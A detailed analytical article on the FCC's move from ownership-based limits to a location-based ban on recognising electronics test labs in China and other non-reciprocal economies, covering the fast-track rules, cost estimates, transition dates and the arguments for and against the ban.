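Many labs in China kept their recognition mainly because the ban depended on who owned or directed a lab, and many had private or foreign owners. The FCC noted that telecommunication certification bodies (TCBs) owned a number of the labs in countries without a mutual recognition agreement. Since no TCB is in China, a lab that belonged to one would usually pass unless a state-owned company held a large enough share of the lab. The FCC has not published its reasoning on each lab that stayed, so it is unclear how many passed because they had a Western parent and how many because they had private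 Chinese owners.

The Commerce Department's definition of a foreign adversary's reach includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of such a country. The FCC left those words out of its test in May 2025. If the test had included them, every lab in China would probably have failed, including the branches of American companies.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted the broader test. It argued that Chinese security laws can force any company in the country to cooperate with the intelligence services, so a private lab cannot show that it is independent. If this is right, the FCC's distinction between state and private labs leaves most of the risk in place.

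EMTEK (Shenzhen), a lab recognised by the FCC, illustrates the gap. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and other business risks, reported that EMTEK held three Chinese military production licences, yet the lab is not on the FCC's April 2026 list. A licence is not a shareholding and does not by itself prove that the military directs the lab.

### The FCC's first refusal to exclude labs by country

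In 2024 the FCC considered a simpler rule, asking whether it should stop recognising any lab in a foreign adversary country that had no mutual recognition agreement with the United States. TIA warned that changing the rules for such labs could disrupt the global technology market and damage American competitiveness, and urged the agency to consult industry and trade officials first.

In paragraph 112 of the May 2025 order, the FCC decided not to impose a wider ban "at this time". It expected the ownership rules to reduce the threat from foreign labs. It also admitted that it knew little about who owned or controlled the labs in its programme, so it could not predict well what a wider ban would do. It thought it should start with lists compiled by agencies with national security expertise. The FCC also wrote that it was unclear whether excluding labs for their location, rather than for who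 owned them, would achieve its aim.

These were good reasons for caution, given how much of the testing took place in China. But the FCC treated the decision as temporary. It said it would review the labs' ownership reports, then assess with other agencies whether a wider ban was necessary and what harm it might do.

In the same document, the FCC asked the public whether it should go further and bar every lab under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, or every lab that has its headquarters in such a country or is at least 20 per cent owned from there. It also asked how quickly labs elsewhere could replace those in China, and how much of the cost would fall on American consumers. Other questions were whether China's domestic testing requirement unfairly drew work to Chinese labs, and whether the FCC should prepare for a war over Taiwan that could cut off access to them.

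The FCC received 59 comments and two replies. Some of the comments, including those of SGS North America and the Consumer Technology Association, date from August 2025, before the ownership rules took effect and before the FCC could have collected the reports it said it wanted to review. In April 2026, eleven months after declining to exclude labs by country, the FCC proposed to do so.

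## The April 2026 proposal to judge labs by country

On 30 April 2026 all three FCC commissioners approved final rules that gave faster treatment to some devices tested in the United States and partner countries. In the same document, they proposed to stop recognising labs in all other countries, including China. Until the FCC acted on the proposal, a lab in Shenzhen that had passed the ownership test could continue testing for the American market.

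The FCC's commissioners voted to start a rulemaking, the process in which an American agency proposes a rule, takes comments and then decides. The vote did not ban any labs, and the FCC wrote in the rulemaking document that it was not adopting further restrictions based on mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) "at this time". Some people still thought the ban had already passed. In Compliance's *FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries* reported that the commissioners had voted for a rulemaking that "will ban recognition" of such labs.

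| Measure | What the FCC did on 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Priority in Pre-Approval Guidance (PAG) for devices tested in Trusted Test Labs | Adopted, with effect from 15 June |
| Disclosure of where lab and TCB staff work | Adopted, with effect from 15 June |
| New procedures for checking devices already on sale | Told its engineering office, OET, to write them |
| Confidential reporting channel | Told OET to create it |
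| Single list of prohibited entities | Told OET to compile it |
| End of recognition for labs, TCBs and accreditation bodies in non-reciprocal economies | Proposed |
| Fee, waiting period or heavier auditing before a ban | Asked for comments |

### Faster reviews for trusted labs

A Trusted Test Lab is a recognised lab in the United States or a reciprocal economy. An economy is reciprocal if it has either an MRA or a trade agreement that guarantees equal treatment to American testing bodies. The FCC lists 17 free trade partners, including Canada, Mexico, Australia and South Korea. It also counts nine newer Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, signed under President Trump, but names only eight partners: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia.

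The Trusted Test Lab label therefore depends on a lab's location and on trade agreements, and involves no closer inspection of the lab. A recognised lab in Cambodia would qualify, but an equally competent lab in India would not, because the FCC lists no reciprocal agreement with India. The 2025 ownership ban still applies everywhere, so a lab in Canada owned by the Chinese state cannot qualify.

These labs' customers benefit from a quicker PAG review by FCC staff. The FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Best Practices* (2026) gives examples of devices that need PAG, including push-to-talk radios, portable transmitters that operate above 6 GHz, and devices that adjust their power while transmitting to stay within limits on human exposure. A modern smartphone may need PAG for several reasons.

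The FCC promised trusted labs a separate, shorter queue and a shorter list of device categories that need pre-approval guidance (PAG). If the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology dropped push-to-talk radios from the list for trusted labs, for example, a certification body could approve a radio tested in Texas without consulting FCC staff, but would still have to consult them if the same radio were tested in Shenzhen.

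The fast track is a real incentive for a company launching a new phone, but it offers little to a maker of ordinary Bluetooth earbuds, which do not normally need PAG. The incentive is therefore weakest for the ordinary products that Chinese labs seem to dominate.

OET still had to settle the details, and on 21 May it asked which categories it should drop and how to treat a device tested in more than one lab. A manufacturer could send a difficult measurement to California and do the rest in Shenzhen, so OET asked whether only the part tested in a trusted lab should get priority. Comments were due on 22 June, a week after the fast-track rule took effect.

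In *Best Practices to Implement the Fast-Track Priority Review Process* (2026), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents electronics companies, supported the programme and asked OET to simplify it further.

### How the FCC estimated the benefits

The FCC estimated that the fast track would save applicants about $770,000 a year. It assumed that a PAG review lasts four weeks, the middle of the typical range, and that an applicant's engineers would save eight hours in each of those weeks, or 32 hours in all. At $120 an hour, twice the average wage of an electrical engineer to allow for benefits and overheads, that comes to $3,840 per application.

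The FCC then assumed that the fast track would affect 10 per cent of applications from trusted labs. In 2025 it reviewed about 579 PAG applications submitted through American labs and TCBs. Ten per cent of these, rounded down, is 57, and 57 × $3,840 is $218,880, which the FCC gives as $218,000 in its main text and $219,000 in a footnote. For trusted labs abroad, it took 10 per cent of 1,442 applications, or 144, and arrived at about $552,000.

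The 1,442 are almost certainly applications, although the FCC describes them in the footnote as "Trusted Test Labs outside the United States". The FCC counts only 603 recognised labs worldwide, and it treats 10 per cent of the 1,442 as 144 applications.

Trusted labs therefore already handled about 60 per cent of PAG applications. Putting that many in a priority queue would not save them much time unless OET also hires staff or reviews fewer devices. With the same staff, the other 1,348 or so applications would probably wait longer, and the FCC did not count that delay as a cost.

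The 32-hour saving is also doubtful. The FCC writes that an applicant spends about eight hours answering questions "during the PAG review" and then multiplies that by four weeks. If the eight hours cover the whole review, the saving falls to $960 per application, or about $193,000 a year for all 201 applications.

A shorter queue also does not mean FCC staff will ask fewer questions. Engineers save time only if the FCC skips the review, and the agency does mention "waiving" it in its footnotes. The 10 per cent may therefore be a guess at the share of devices OET would exempt, but the FCC gives no source for the figure, and OET had not yet chosen the categories.

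Even the number of applications is uncertain. The FCC's other workload figure for 2025 is 1,202 PAG "items". One phone can involve several items, so this figure should be higher than the number of applications, but it is lower.

The FCC compared these savings with a cost of about $16,000 a year for reporting where staff work. It assumed a bookkeeper at each lab and TCB would spend one hour on this every two years. Even the lower estimate of the savings is well above that cost, so the fast track is probably worthwhile by the FCC's estimates. Its main benefit may be earlier product launches, which the agency did not try to value.

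The FCC did not estimate the cost of moving tests to trusted labs, because companies would switch only if it suited them. This was reasonable for a voluntary fast track, but it meant the FCC proposed a compulsory move without a cost estimate.

### Where the staff work and who checks the products

Labs and TCBs must now tell the FCC how many people they employ on FCC testing or certification, and where. The accreditation body A2LA had pointed out that a lab's employees may work remotely from another country. An American lab might, for example, have engineers in Shenzhen who analyse its measurements.

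The FCC's 9 April fact sheet described this as a list of foreign employees. The final rule covers American staff as well, but requires only numbers and business addresses. It does not limit how many employees may be in China, so its effect depends on what the FCC does with the information.

The Spanish testing company Applus considered the requirement a burden with too little benefit, and China's market regulator argued that it broke World Trade Organization rules against discrimination. The FCC rejected both objections. It told the Chinese regulator that those rules did not cover accreditation requirements for testing bodies.

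The FCC also wanted better checks on products after they go on sale, but left the new procedures to OET. The FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026) states that most devices in these checks go back to the lab that tested them for certification. A lab that made an error the first time may well repeat it, and a dishonest lab has good reason to confirm its own report.

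OET asked whether some of the checks should be done in a different lab. It also asked about testing devices "out of the box", without the manufacturer's special test software, and about choosing more products that transmit close to the legal limit. Such checks could expose bad testing in any country, including partner countries, where a location rule does nothing about careless labs.

The FCC told its Office of Engineering and Technology to set up a confidential channel for people in the industry to report suspected violations and security concerns, an idea from the Justice Department's National Security Division. A telecommunication certification body that suspects a lab of faking results may also depend on that lab for business, so its staff may hesitate to complain openly.

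TCBs had complained that they had to search several agencies' lists to find out whether an applicant was a prohibited entity. One of them, CKC Certification Services, wanted a live database that would mark names with instructions such as "reject" or "hold". The FCC ordered a single list, but promised to make it machine-readable only as far as its "limited resources" allow.

As Garmin had asked, the 30 days that a publicly traded American company has to report a new or former 5 per cent shareholder now start when the company learns of the change, not when the change happens. The ownership reports remained on hold because the FCC again postponed that part of the rules without setting a date.

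### What the country ban would have covered

Under the proposal, the FCC would refuse to recognize any lab located in a non-reciprocal economy, or testing "from within" one, and would withdraw recognition from any such lab that already had it. A private lab in Shenzhen would lose recognition regardless of who owned it, including the Shenzhen branch of a Swiss or American testing company.

Besides labs in China, the proposal would have excluded labs in India, the Philippines and Thailand, which were not on the FCC's lists of trade partners. Swiss labs would apparently have been excluded too, because the FCC's agreement with the European Free Trade Association covers only the members that also belong to the European Economic Area. Labs in Indonesia would have stayed eligible because of the country's new trade agreement with the United States.

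Carr said that countries wanting to keep their labs in the programme should sign a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). But the FCC cannot conclude one itself, since the US Trade Representative generally negotiates MRAs. Under the proposal, the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology would only publish and update the list of reciprocal economies.

The FCC also kept open the option of barring labs in foreign adversary countries, instead of the reciprocity rule or in addition to it. Such a ban would still exclude labs in China, but not those in India or Thailand. The testing company RF Safety Laboratory had suggested excluding labs in countries that require products to be tested domestically, which would have made China's own testing rules the deciding factor.

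The proposal would change little for TCBs, because a foreign TCB already had to be in an MRA country. It could have affected accreditation bodies much more than the FCC probably intended. One paragraph of the draft applies to any body that "conducts accreditation in" a country without a reciprocal agreement, which includes the three American organisations that accredit labs in China. Under a literal reading, they could have lost their recognition, even for their work with labs in the United States, unless they stopped working in China. Another paragraph uses the narrower phrase "from within", which would not cover an American body whose staff only visit a Chinese lab.

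The FCC may have written the proposed rules in a hurry. The contents page of its 9 April draft lists no appendix for them, so the agency probably added one in the three weeks before the vote.

### Could the FCC recognise these labs at all?

The contradiction in the FCC's existing rules was between sections 2.951(a)(8) and 2.948(f)(2). Section 2.951(a)(8) says a foreign lab's application for recognition must name the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) that covers it. On a strict reading, a lab in Shenzhen could never complete an application, because China has no MRA with the United States. But section 2.948(f)(2) allows for labs in a country that "does not have an MRA with the United States".

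The rules make more sense if a lab must name an MRA only when its country has one. This reading fits the FCC's 2014 decision to accept labs in countries without an MRA. If every lab had to name one, OET should not have recognised the hundreds of labs that it did without one, and section 2.948(f)(2) would have almost no purpose.

In its April document, the FCC asked how to clarify the rules. On the strict reading, it might have tried to stop recognising labs in China without a new rule, but it would have had to explain why it had accepted them for years. A new rule was safer and gave companies time to adjust. However, the FCC's draft would have added the ban to section 2.951 without changing section 2.948(f)(2), which would still have accepted the accreditation of labs that section 2.951 excluded.

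### A fee, a waiting period or a gradual exit

The FCC asked whether it should make testing in non-reciprocal economies more expensive or slower before banning it. Its most concrete idea was an extra fee of perhaps $20,000 for each device tested there. The next highest charge in the FCC's draft fee table is $140.

A fee of this size would hurt companies that sell few devices far more than others. It would add 10 cents to the cost of each pair of earbuds for a company that sells 200,000 pairs, but $40 to the cost of each radio for a company that sells 500 specialised radios. The FCC recognised the problem and asked whether the fee should depend on the type of device or the applicant's annual sales. It also asked whether to raise the fee over time, and whether to spend the money on product checks or on training engineers and technicians.

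The draft table calls the charge "Device Testing in Non-MRA Country". Taken literally, this would include Cambodia, which belongs to none of the eight MRAs but whose labs the FCC would count as trusted because of a trade agreement. The FCC would have needed to correct the label to make the fee match the ban.

The FCC also suggested a compulsory waiting period, during which its staff could look more closely at devices tested in non-reciprocal economies. It suggested more auditing and more checks after sale as well. These would at least be ways to look for bad test results, whereas a fee would apply equally to careful and careless labs. The FCC presented all these measures mainly as steps towards a ban, though it also asked how their costs and benefits would compare with those of an outright ban.

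The FCC could end recognition of all the banned labs on a single date or let each lab's recognition run out when it came up for renewal. Accreditation bodies must reassess labs at least every two years, so the second method would take about two years to remove them all. It would also be arbitrary, because a lab that renewed just before the rule took effect could continue for almost two years, while another might have to stop within weeks.

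The FCC was less certain about the timing than its publicity suggested. In early April it announced that labs in non-reciprocal countries "would be phased out over two years", and it described the proposal the same way on 30 April. But in the formal notice it asked whether any delay was necessary and whether one year would be too long or too short.

### From the comments to the October draft

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 May 2026. The FCC accepted comments until 15 June and replies to them until 14 July. Comments on product checks were due on 19 June and those on the fast track on 22 June, so a trade association commenting on all of them had three deadlines in eight days.

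In a filing on 12 June, the Consumer Technology Association opposed any rule based on a lab's location alone. It asked for a transition of at least three years if the FCC adopted such a rule anyway. It cited the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, which delayed some obligations by two years for software and five for hardware.

CTA also asked the FCC to leave existing approvals in place and not to force companies to break lab contracts that were legal when signed. The draft covered the recognition of labs but did not mention products they had already tested, so a company with a phone on sale would have wanted an explicit promise that its approval would remain valid.

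CTA also asked for a process in which labs and TCBs could submit transition plans for quick approval. It noted that the government already granted conditional approvals for some foreign routers and drones that would otherwise be on the Covered List. It also wanted FCC staff to stop reviewing routine PAG cases in which a qualified lab had followed a clear test method.

The FCC had asked whether the ban should extend to any lab "subject to the jurisdiction or direction" of a non-reciprocal economy, wherever the lab was. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2026) focused on that phrase and urged the agency to define jurisdiction narrowly.

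The definition of jurisdiction matters because a company can be subject to the laws of several countries at once. An American testing group with a branch in Shenzhen must obey Chinese law there. If that were enough to put the whole group under Chinese jurisdiction, its labs in California could lose recognition. A narrow definition could limit the exclusion to the Shenzhen branch. But the FCC had only asked whether to use jurisdiction, and the draft rules referred to where a lab was or did its testing.

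TIA also asked the FCC how many labs it recognised and how many the ban would affect. Manufacturers needed a more precise figure than the FCC's "hundreds", preferably broken down by country, to judge whether the remaining labs could take on the work.

Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language* reports that a trade group for American laboratories also wanted narrower wording and was concerned about restrictions on accreditation. The group was very probably the American Council of Independent Laboratories. One of its objections may therefore have been to the clause that threatened American accreditation bodies working in China. American labs stood to gain customers from a ban, but they would suffer if the bodies that accredit them lost recognition.

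On 7 October, Shepardson (2026) reported in *US FCC to vote to ban all Chinese labs* that the FCC would vote on the proposed ban on 29 October. By then, the period for replies had been over for 12 weeks. The commissioners adopted the ban almost exactly six months after they had proposed it.

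## What the FCC decided on 29 October 2026

From 1 December 2028 the FCC will stop recognising test labs, telecommunication certification bodies (TCBs) and accreditation bodies in China and other non-reciprocal economies. It will also bar anyone from doing testing, certification or accreditation for its programme in those economies. China's Commerce Ministry described the rule this way in a 30 October statement, reported in *美国联邦通信委员会投票通过检测实验室限制措施，商务部回应* (2026) by the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

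The ban on bodies located in China excludes a lab in Shenzhen. The ban on work done in China goes further, because it also stops a lab registered in California from renting a test chamber in Shenzhen and sending its engineers there to take measurements.

Reports of the vote leave out most of the definitions. The April draft includes them, though the FCC may have changed some of the wording before the vote.

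### The vote and the figures behind it

The FCC published the meeting agenda on 7 October. Reuters had reported the December 2028 starting date before the commissioners met, according to *美联邦通信委员会打压中国机构，美国业界却先喊疼？* (2026), an article on the news site ifeng (凤凰网), so the date was probably in the draft rather than a late concession. It gives companies 25 months from the vote, close to the two-year phase-out that the FCC had advertised in April and well short of the three years or more that the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted.

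FCC officials presented new data on 28 October, and *Not a Ban—a Squeeze* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on Chinese technology, reported the figures two days later. In 2007, about 13 per cent of certification applications involved a testing facility in China and 31 per cent involved one in the United States. By 2025, the shares were 82.3 per cent for China and 3.6 per cent for the United States.

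The 2007 figure contradicts the FCC's claim in April that it had allowed testing only in the United States and partner countries until 2015. Labs in China already did the testing for about one in eight applications in 2007, before the 2015 policy that the agency blames. But the data cover only two years, so they don't show how much of the later growth came before 2015.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr's figure of 82 per cent is a share of applications for certification, though *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* quotes it as a share of "electronics". A phone that sells ten million units counts once, as does a specialised radio that sells 500. The figure excludes products under a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), because their suppliers file no application.

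Carr argued that labs see confidential information months before a product goes on sale and could let insecure equipment into the country. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, he also announced that the FCC had recently found four labs in China that it suspected of reusing test results for different products. The agency was investigating the products but had not taken formal enforcement action. The new rule will not remove these labs before December 2028, so the FCC would have to use its existing powers to act against them sooner.

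Carr, his fellow Republican Olivia Trusty, and Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, voted unanimously. In April, Trusty had said that Americans thinking about national security rarely consider where the devices in their homes were made or tested (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026). Gomez had voted for the April proposal without issuing a separate statement.

The commissioners also streamlined approval for devices tested in American labs or in countries that pose no national security risk, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*. This was probably the next stage of the April fast track for Pre-Approval Guidance (PAG). In May the FCC asked how to run the fast track, including whether labs should have a way to flag eligible devices. Replies closed on 6 July.

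"Countries that pose no national security risk" is a loose description of who benefits, because the April definition depends on reciprocity. The definition excludes labs in India, even though India is not on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries.

### Which bodies the rule affects

The rule covers labs, TCBs and the organisations that accredit labs. In China it will remove only labs, because China has no TCBs and three American organisations accredit the labs there.

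Those three organisations will apparently have to stop accrediting labs in China for FCC purposes. The Commerce Ministry's description suggests that they can still accredit labs in Texas, which would be a milder result than one paragraph of the April draft could have produced. The outcome depends on the exact wording of the final rule.

The FCC seems to have chosen a single end date for all labs. In April, it had also considered having each lab stop when its renewal came due. With a single date, a lab in Shenzhen due for reassessment in 2027 should be able to renew and keep working until the end of November 2028.

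### Foreign-owned labs in China and Chinese-owned labs abroad

Labs in China will lose recognition even if they are American- or European-owned. This includes the Shenzhen branch of the Swiss group SGS. CTB with Zhou Zhou also expected the FCC to disregard a foreign registration if the testing stayed in China.

Remote work is harder to classify. Suppose a lab in California measures a phone and sends the readings to its own staff in Shenzhen, who analyse them and draft the report. The Commerce Ministry described the ban as covering work done in non-reciprocal economies, which on a strict reading could include what the Shenzhen staff do. Since June, labs have had to tell the FCC where their employees work, so the agency could at least find such arrangements.

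A Chinese-owned lab in a reciprocal economy can probably continue testing. For example, the three private founders of a Shenzhen lab could open a second one in Jakarta. Indonesia counts as reciprocal because of its recent trade agreement with the United States, and two American organisations have permission to accredit labs there. The new lab would still have to pass the 2025 ownership test.

The main threat to the Jakarta lab is the broader rule that the FCC considered in April, which was based on jurisdiction as well as location. That rule might have disqualified the lab just for having a Chinese parent company. The ministry's summary mentions only location, and CTB with Zhou Zhou assumed that large testing groups could move work to new labs overseas, so the FCC probably did not adopt it.

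### Tests under way and devices already approved

CTB with Zhou Zhou reported that the FCC included transition arrangements for equipment already authorized and applications already received. A phone certified in 2027 using a test report from a Shenzhen laboratory should therefore remain legal to import and sell after the ban begins.

For new products, the deadline seems to apply to the day the application arrives, not the day testing starts. Suppose a lab in Shenzhen finishes testing speakers for two manufacturers on 24 November 2028. One manufacturer applies to a TCB on 28 November and should be able to rely on the report. The other waits until 5 December for its user manual and may have to repeat the tests in another country, even though the lab was recognized when it did them. Tests still in progress on 1 December may also have to be repeated.

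TCBs often find gaps in applications, so the FCC would need to decide whether one that arrives in November without its circuit diagram counts as "received." It would also need to decide how long an old application can remain open. If it is lenient, companies could rush to submit incomplete applications in the last weeks of November.

A device's approval may not cover later versions. If the manufacturer changes the antenna of an approved phone in 2029, the original certification should remain valid, but a lab in the United States or a reciprocal economy would probably have to make the new measurements. The same problem could arise in checks on products already on sale, because TCBs usually send samples back to the lab that first tested the product.

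### Products on the self-declaration route

The rule probably does not affect products authorised through a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC). Suppliers using SDoC do not need a recognised lab, so a Shenzhen lab that lost recognition could still test their LED bulbs or wired computer mice.

The 2025 ownership rules support this reading. When the FCC wanted to keep state-owned labs out of SDoC testing, it wrote a separate prohibition. The April proposal on location instead relied on recognition of labs.

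However, the Commerce Ministry described a ban on "FCC-related" testing in non-reciprocal economies, which could cover SDoC if the final text is equally broad. That would be a major extension of the April proposal, and manufacturers of household electronics would probably have noticed it.

Many products will fall under both systems. A laptop maker, for example, could send the radio tests to Taiwan and keep the rest in China. This split may not last, because the FCC proposed tighter self-declaration rules in July in a separate case, according to LexBlog.

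### Which economies count as reciprocal

Press reports described the excluded countries as those that deny reciprocal treatment to American labs. The April draft used a more formal test, based on whether a country had a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) or a suitable trade agreement. A country without either would be non-reciprocal even if it accepted every American test report.

Of the eight MRAs, those with the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Israel and Mexico are fairly simple to apply. The agreement with the European Free Trade Association leaves out Switzerland. The two regional arrangements, for the Americas and the Asia-Pacific, are harder to apply because membership alone is not enough, as China's case shows.

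Free trade agreements cover 17 partners, including Australia, Chile, Morocco and South Korea. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which the FCC quotes, guarantees equal treatment in fees and procedures as well as in recognition.

The newest group is the nine Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. On 21 May the FCC still named only eight partners. Two of them, El Salvador and Guatemala, already had free trade agreements, so the eight add at most six economies: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia.

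Some of these "reciprocal" deals are not fully reciprocal. The clause that the FCC quotes from the Malaysian agreement requires Malaysia to treat American testing bodies no less favorably than its own, but does not contain a matching American promise. The FCC also describes the nine agreements as "signed" without indicating which have entered into force, and apparently treats a signature as enough.

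The FCC's accreditation arrangements help to determine an economy's status where its lists leave that unclear. The three American organisations that may accredit labs in India, Thailand and the Philippines are not permitted to do so in Taiwan, Vietnam or Hong Kong, so any recognised labs in those last three economies should have qualified through the Asia-Pacific arrangement.

| Economy | Probable status | Evidence |
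|---|---|---|
| India | Non-reciprocal | No MRA and no listed trade agreement |
| Thailand and the Philippines | Non-reciprocal | Members of the Asia-Pacific group, but with no working MRA and no listed trade agreement |
| Taiwan | Reciprocal | Has an established testing industry, whose labs should have qualified through the Asia-Pacific arrangement |
| Vietnam | Unclear, perhaps reciprocal | Member of the Asia-Pacific group, but the lack of special accreditation permission could simply mean that it has few labs |
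| Hong Kong | Unclear | Separate member of the Asia-Pacific group, but part of China on the US list of foreign adversaries |

Hong Kong matters most to companies in Shenzhen because it is just across the border. If Hong Kong's labs keep their recognition, an engineer could take a prototype there and bring it back the same day. But in April, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from certifying electronics* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) reported that the proposal would exclude every lab in Hong Kong as well as mainland China. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on Hong Kong labs without written confirmation from the FCC.

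An economy with reciprocal status may still have no usable lab. The three American organisations have no permission to accredit labs in Cambodia or Bangladesh, and neither country belongs to the Asia-Pacific group. Someone would have to arrange accreditation before a lab there could test for the FCC.

Under the April draft, FCC staff would update the list without another vote by the commissioners, so India could become reciprocal by signing an agreement. A country could presumably drop off the list if its trade agreement collapsed, which is a risk for anyone planning to build an expensive lab in Malaysia or Indonesia.

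### The Shenzhen earbuds after December 2028

Suppose the Shenzhen company that was selling Bluetooth earbuds in the United States designs a new model in early 2029. It can still take a prototype to the lab down the road to measure the transmitter, find a stray signal and help the engineers fix it, because the lab doesn't need FCC recognition for this preliminary work.

The results will not count towards certification, however. For the formal tests, the company must send samples to a recognised lab in the United States or a reciprocal economy. If it chooses a lab in Taiwan, the staff there take the measurements and write the report.

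A failure is now more awkward because the engineers in Shenzhen can try to reproduce the fault in their local lab, but the lab in Taiwan must test the corrected version. It is therefore important that the preliminary tests predict the formal results well. If the two labs use the same methods and similar equipment, most samples should pass on the first attempt.

The application to a TCB hardly changes. The faster review for trusted labs will not help much because ordinary Bluetooth earbuds do not normally need PAG. If the charging case has no radio, it can probably still be tested in Shenzhen under SDoC, provided no prohibited entity owns or controls the lab.

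Products tested in Taiwan would still face restrictions on the product itself. In July the FCC banned new approvals for devices with "smart" components from companies on the Covered List, LexBlog reported. If the Bluetooth chip came from one of those companies, the earbuds could not be approved, wherever they were tested. The FCC has also barred new models of Chinese-made consumer routers, even if they are tested in the United States.

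### What "bans Chinese labs" leaves out

The headline of a Reuters report in the Express Tribune, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), is accurate enough for most readers but misleading for a company deciding where to test. The decision will exclude American-owned labs in Shenzhen, but a Chinese-owned lab in Indonesia may qualify. Labs in India and Thailand will also be excluded, although neither country is on a list of adversaries. Labs in China can still test anything that does not need an FCC-recognised report.

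A similar Tom's Hardware headline in April was even less accurate. The commissioners had only voted to propose the ban by then, and labs in China did not certify electronics. The article also gave China's share of testing as about 75 per cent, but the FCC's figure of "more than 75 per cent" covered all countries without reciprocal commitments.

CTB with Zhou Zhou was more careful about location but wrongly suggested that American testing agencies would have to check Chinese robot vacuums for spyware. The rule changes where labs test a vacuum's radio but does not add a software inspection, so a vacuum with spyware could still pass in California.

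The rule excludes labs because of their location, so reports about labs with military connections can also give the wrong idea of how it works. EMTEK, the Shenzhen lab that Kharon linked to military production licences, will lose recognition in 2028, but so will a neighbouring lab with no military connection, and the FCC does not need to prove anything about either of them. If EMTEK's owners opened a lab in a reciprocal economy, the FCC could not exclude it because of its location and would have to return to the 2025 ownership test.

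### Legal status in early December 2026

The rule had not taken effect by early December, and labs in China could still test for certification if they met the ownership rules. No lawsuit or petition for reconsideration had become public.

It is less clear whether the rule had appeared in the Federal Register. It was not among six recent FCC notices listed alongside PolicyRisk's *FCC Corrects Telecom Lab Rules, Including a Missing Word* (2025), but six notices are too few to tell. A five-week delay would not be unusual. The FCC (2025) adopted its ownership rules on 22 May 2025 and published them 11 weeks later, on 7 August, though the April 2026 proposal took only 15 days.

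The deadlines for challenging an FCC rule normally run from its publication. Opponents then have 30 days to ask the commissioners to reconsider the rule and 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. If the FCC had not yet published the rule, the lack of a lawsuit would be weak evidence that the industry had accepted the ban.

The published text may also need corrections. PolicyRisk records that the FCC amended the 2025 ownership rules on 26 August, less than three weeks after publishing them, to add a missing word and postpone some deadlines indefinitely. A similar postponement could help labs in China, but companies cannot count on one. Late publication alone would not delay the ban, because its date of 1 December 2028 is fixed.

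A change of government would probably also come too late to help. The next president takes office in January 2029, seven weeks after the ban begins, so a new FCC majority would have to decide whether to readmit labs that had already lost recognition.

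## The reasons for the ban and the objections to them

The FCC gives four reasons for excluding labs in China: the labs could let insecure equipment into the United States, they could steal designs, American law is hard to enforce against them, and China does not treat American labs equally. These reasons support different rules. If the danger is that Chinese law can force a lab to spy, the FCC should exclude every lab in China for as long as that law exists. If the complaint is about reciprocity, labs in Shenzhen could return as soon as China signed a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), even with the same staff and under the same Chinese law.

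### Insecure equipment

A dishonest lab could most easily defeat the system's original purpose, preventing interference. If a cheap two-way radio leaked energy into a band that ambulances use, the lab could copy a cleaner product's readings into its report. The telecommunication certification body (TCB) might notice a recycled graph, but it normally reviews documents rather than measuring the radio. Every TCB is in the United States or an MRA country, which helps prevent corrupt approvals but offers much less protection against convincing false measurements.

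Labs are much less important for stopping spyware. They do not inspect software for security flaws, so an honest lab could pass a camera that secretly sends video abroad. A dishonest lab would also struggle to plant spyware, because it handles only a few samples, not the units that Americans buy. A manufacturer that wanted its product to jam a network could program it to transmit normally during testing, without the lab's help.

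A lab could also help a manufacturer hide forbidden components. TCBs can look for them in photographs of the circuit boards, so the lab could photograph a sample with different chips. But the manufacturer could get the same result by sending that sample to an honest lab. In most of these cases the manufacturer matters more than the lab, and moving the tests to Taiwan would not stop a dishonest manufacturer.

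Communications Daily quoted a warning from the FCC's May 2025 meeting that foreign adversaries "may be exploiting" the programme to certify equipment that would fail a full FCC review. Since then, however, the FCC has documented ordinary fraud. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes a lab that submitted numerous copied test reports. This was very probably SLG-CPC, whose identical reports covered 33 FCC IDs. Copying reports to save time and money can let a faulty radio through, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

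The FCC's unfinished investigation of four labs in China is also about reused test results. The agency has not publicly identified a lab in China that passed a dangerous device on a government's orders.

The FCC also cites the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for the safety of toys and household goods, which withdrew its acceptance of some Chinese labs in January 2026. In the statement that the FCC quotes, CPSC complained that China lacked independent oversight of labs and real protection for whistleblowers, and concluded that it could not rely on "self-attestations or paper compliance alone". This is a better argument for the ban than the risk of sabotage, because it applies to careless labs as well as hostile ones. However, American organisations accredit the FCC's labs in China and reassess them at least every two years, so the FCC already relies on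 more than the labs' claims about themselves.

It is also hard to tell whether labs in China cheat more than others, because the FCC has not published rates of false reports by country. Labs in China test more than four-fifths of newly certified devices, so most cases of fraud would probably involve them even if they cheated no more often than labs elsewhere.

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, objected that the FCC had no specific evidence of violations and was inferring risk from national origin. Chi (2026) reported the remark in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Zhang is wrong to imply that there have been no violations, since the FCC obtained an admission of violations involving SLG-CPC's reports. But the October rule does not depend on any lab's conduct,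 so the objection is fair for labs with clean records.

Supporters of the ban can reply that the FCC would probably not know about sabotage if it happened. Most products that TCBs check after sale go back to the lab that first tested them, which is a poor way to find out whether the lab lied. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that labs in China are safe.

### Theft of designs

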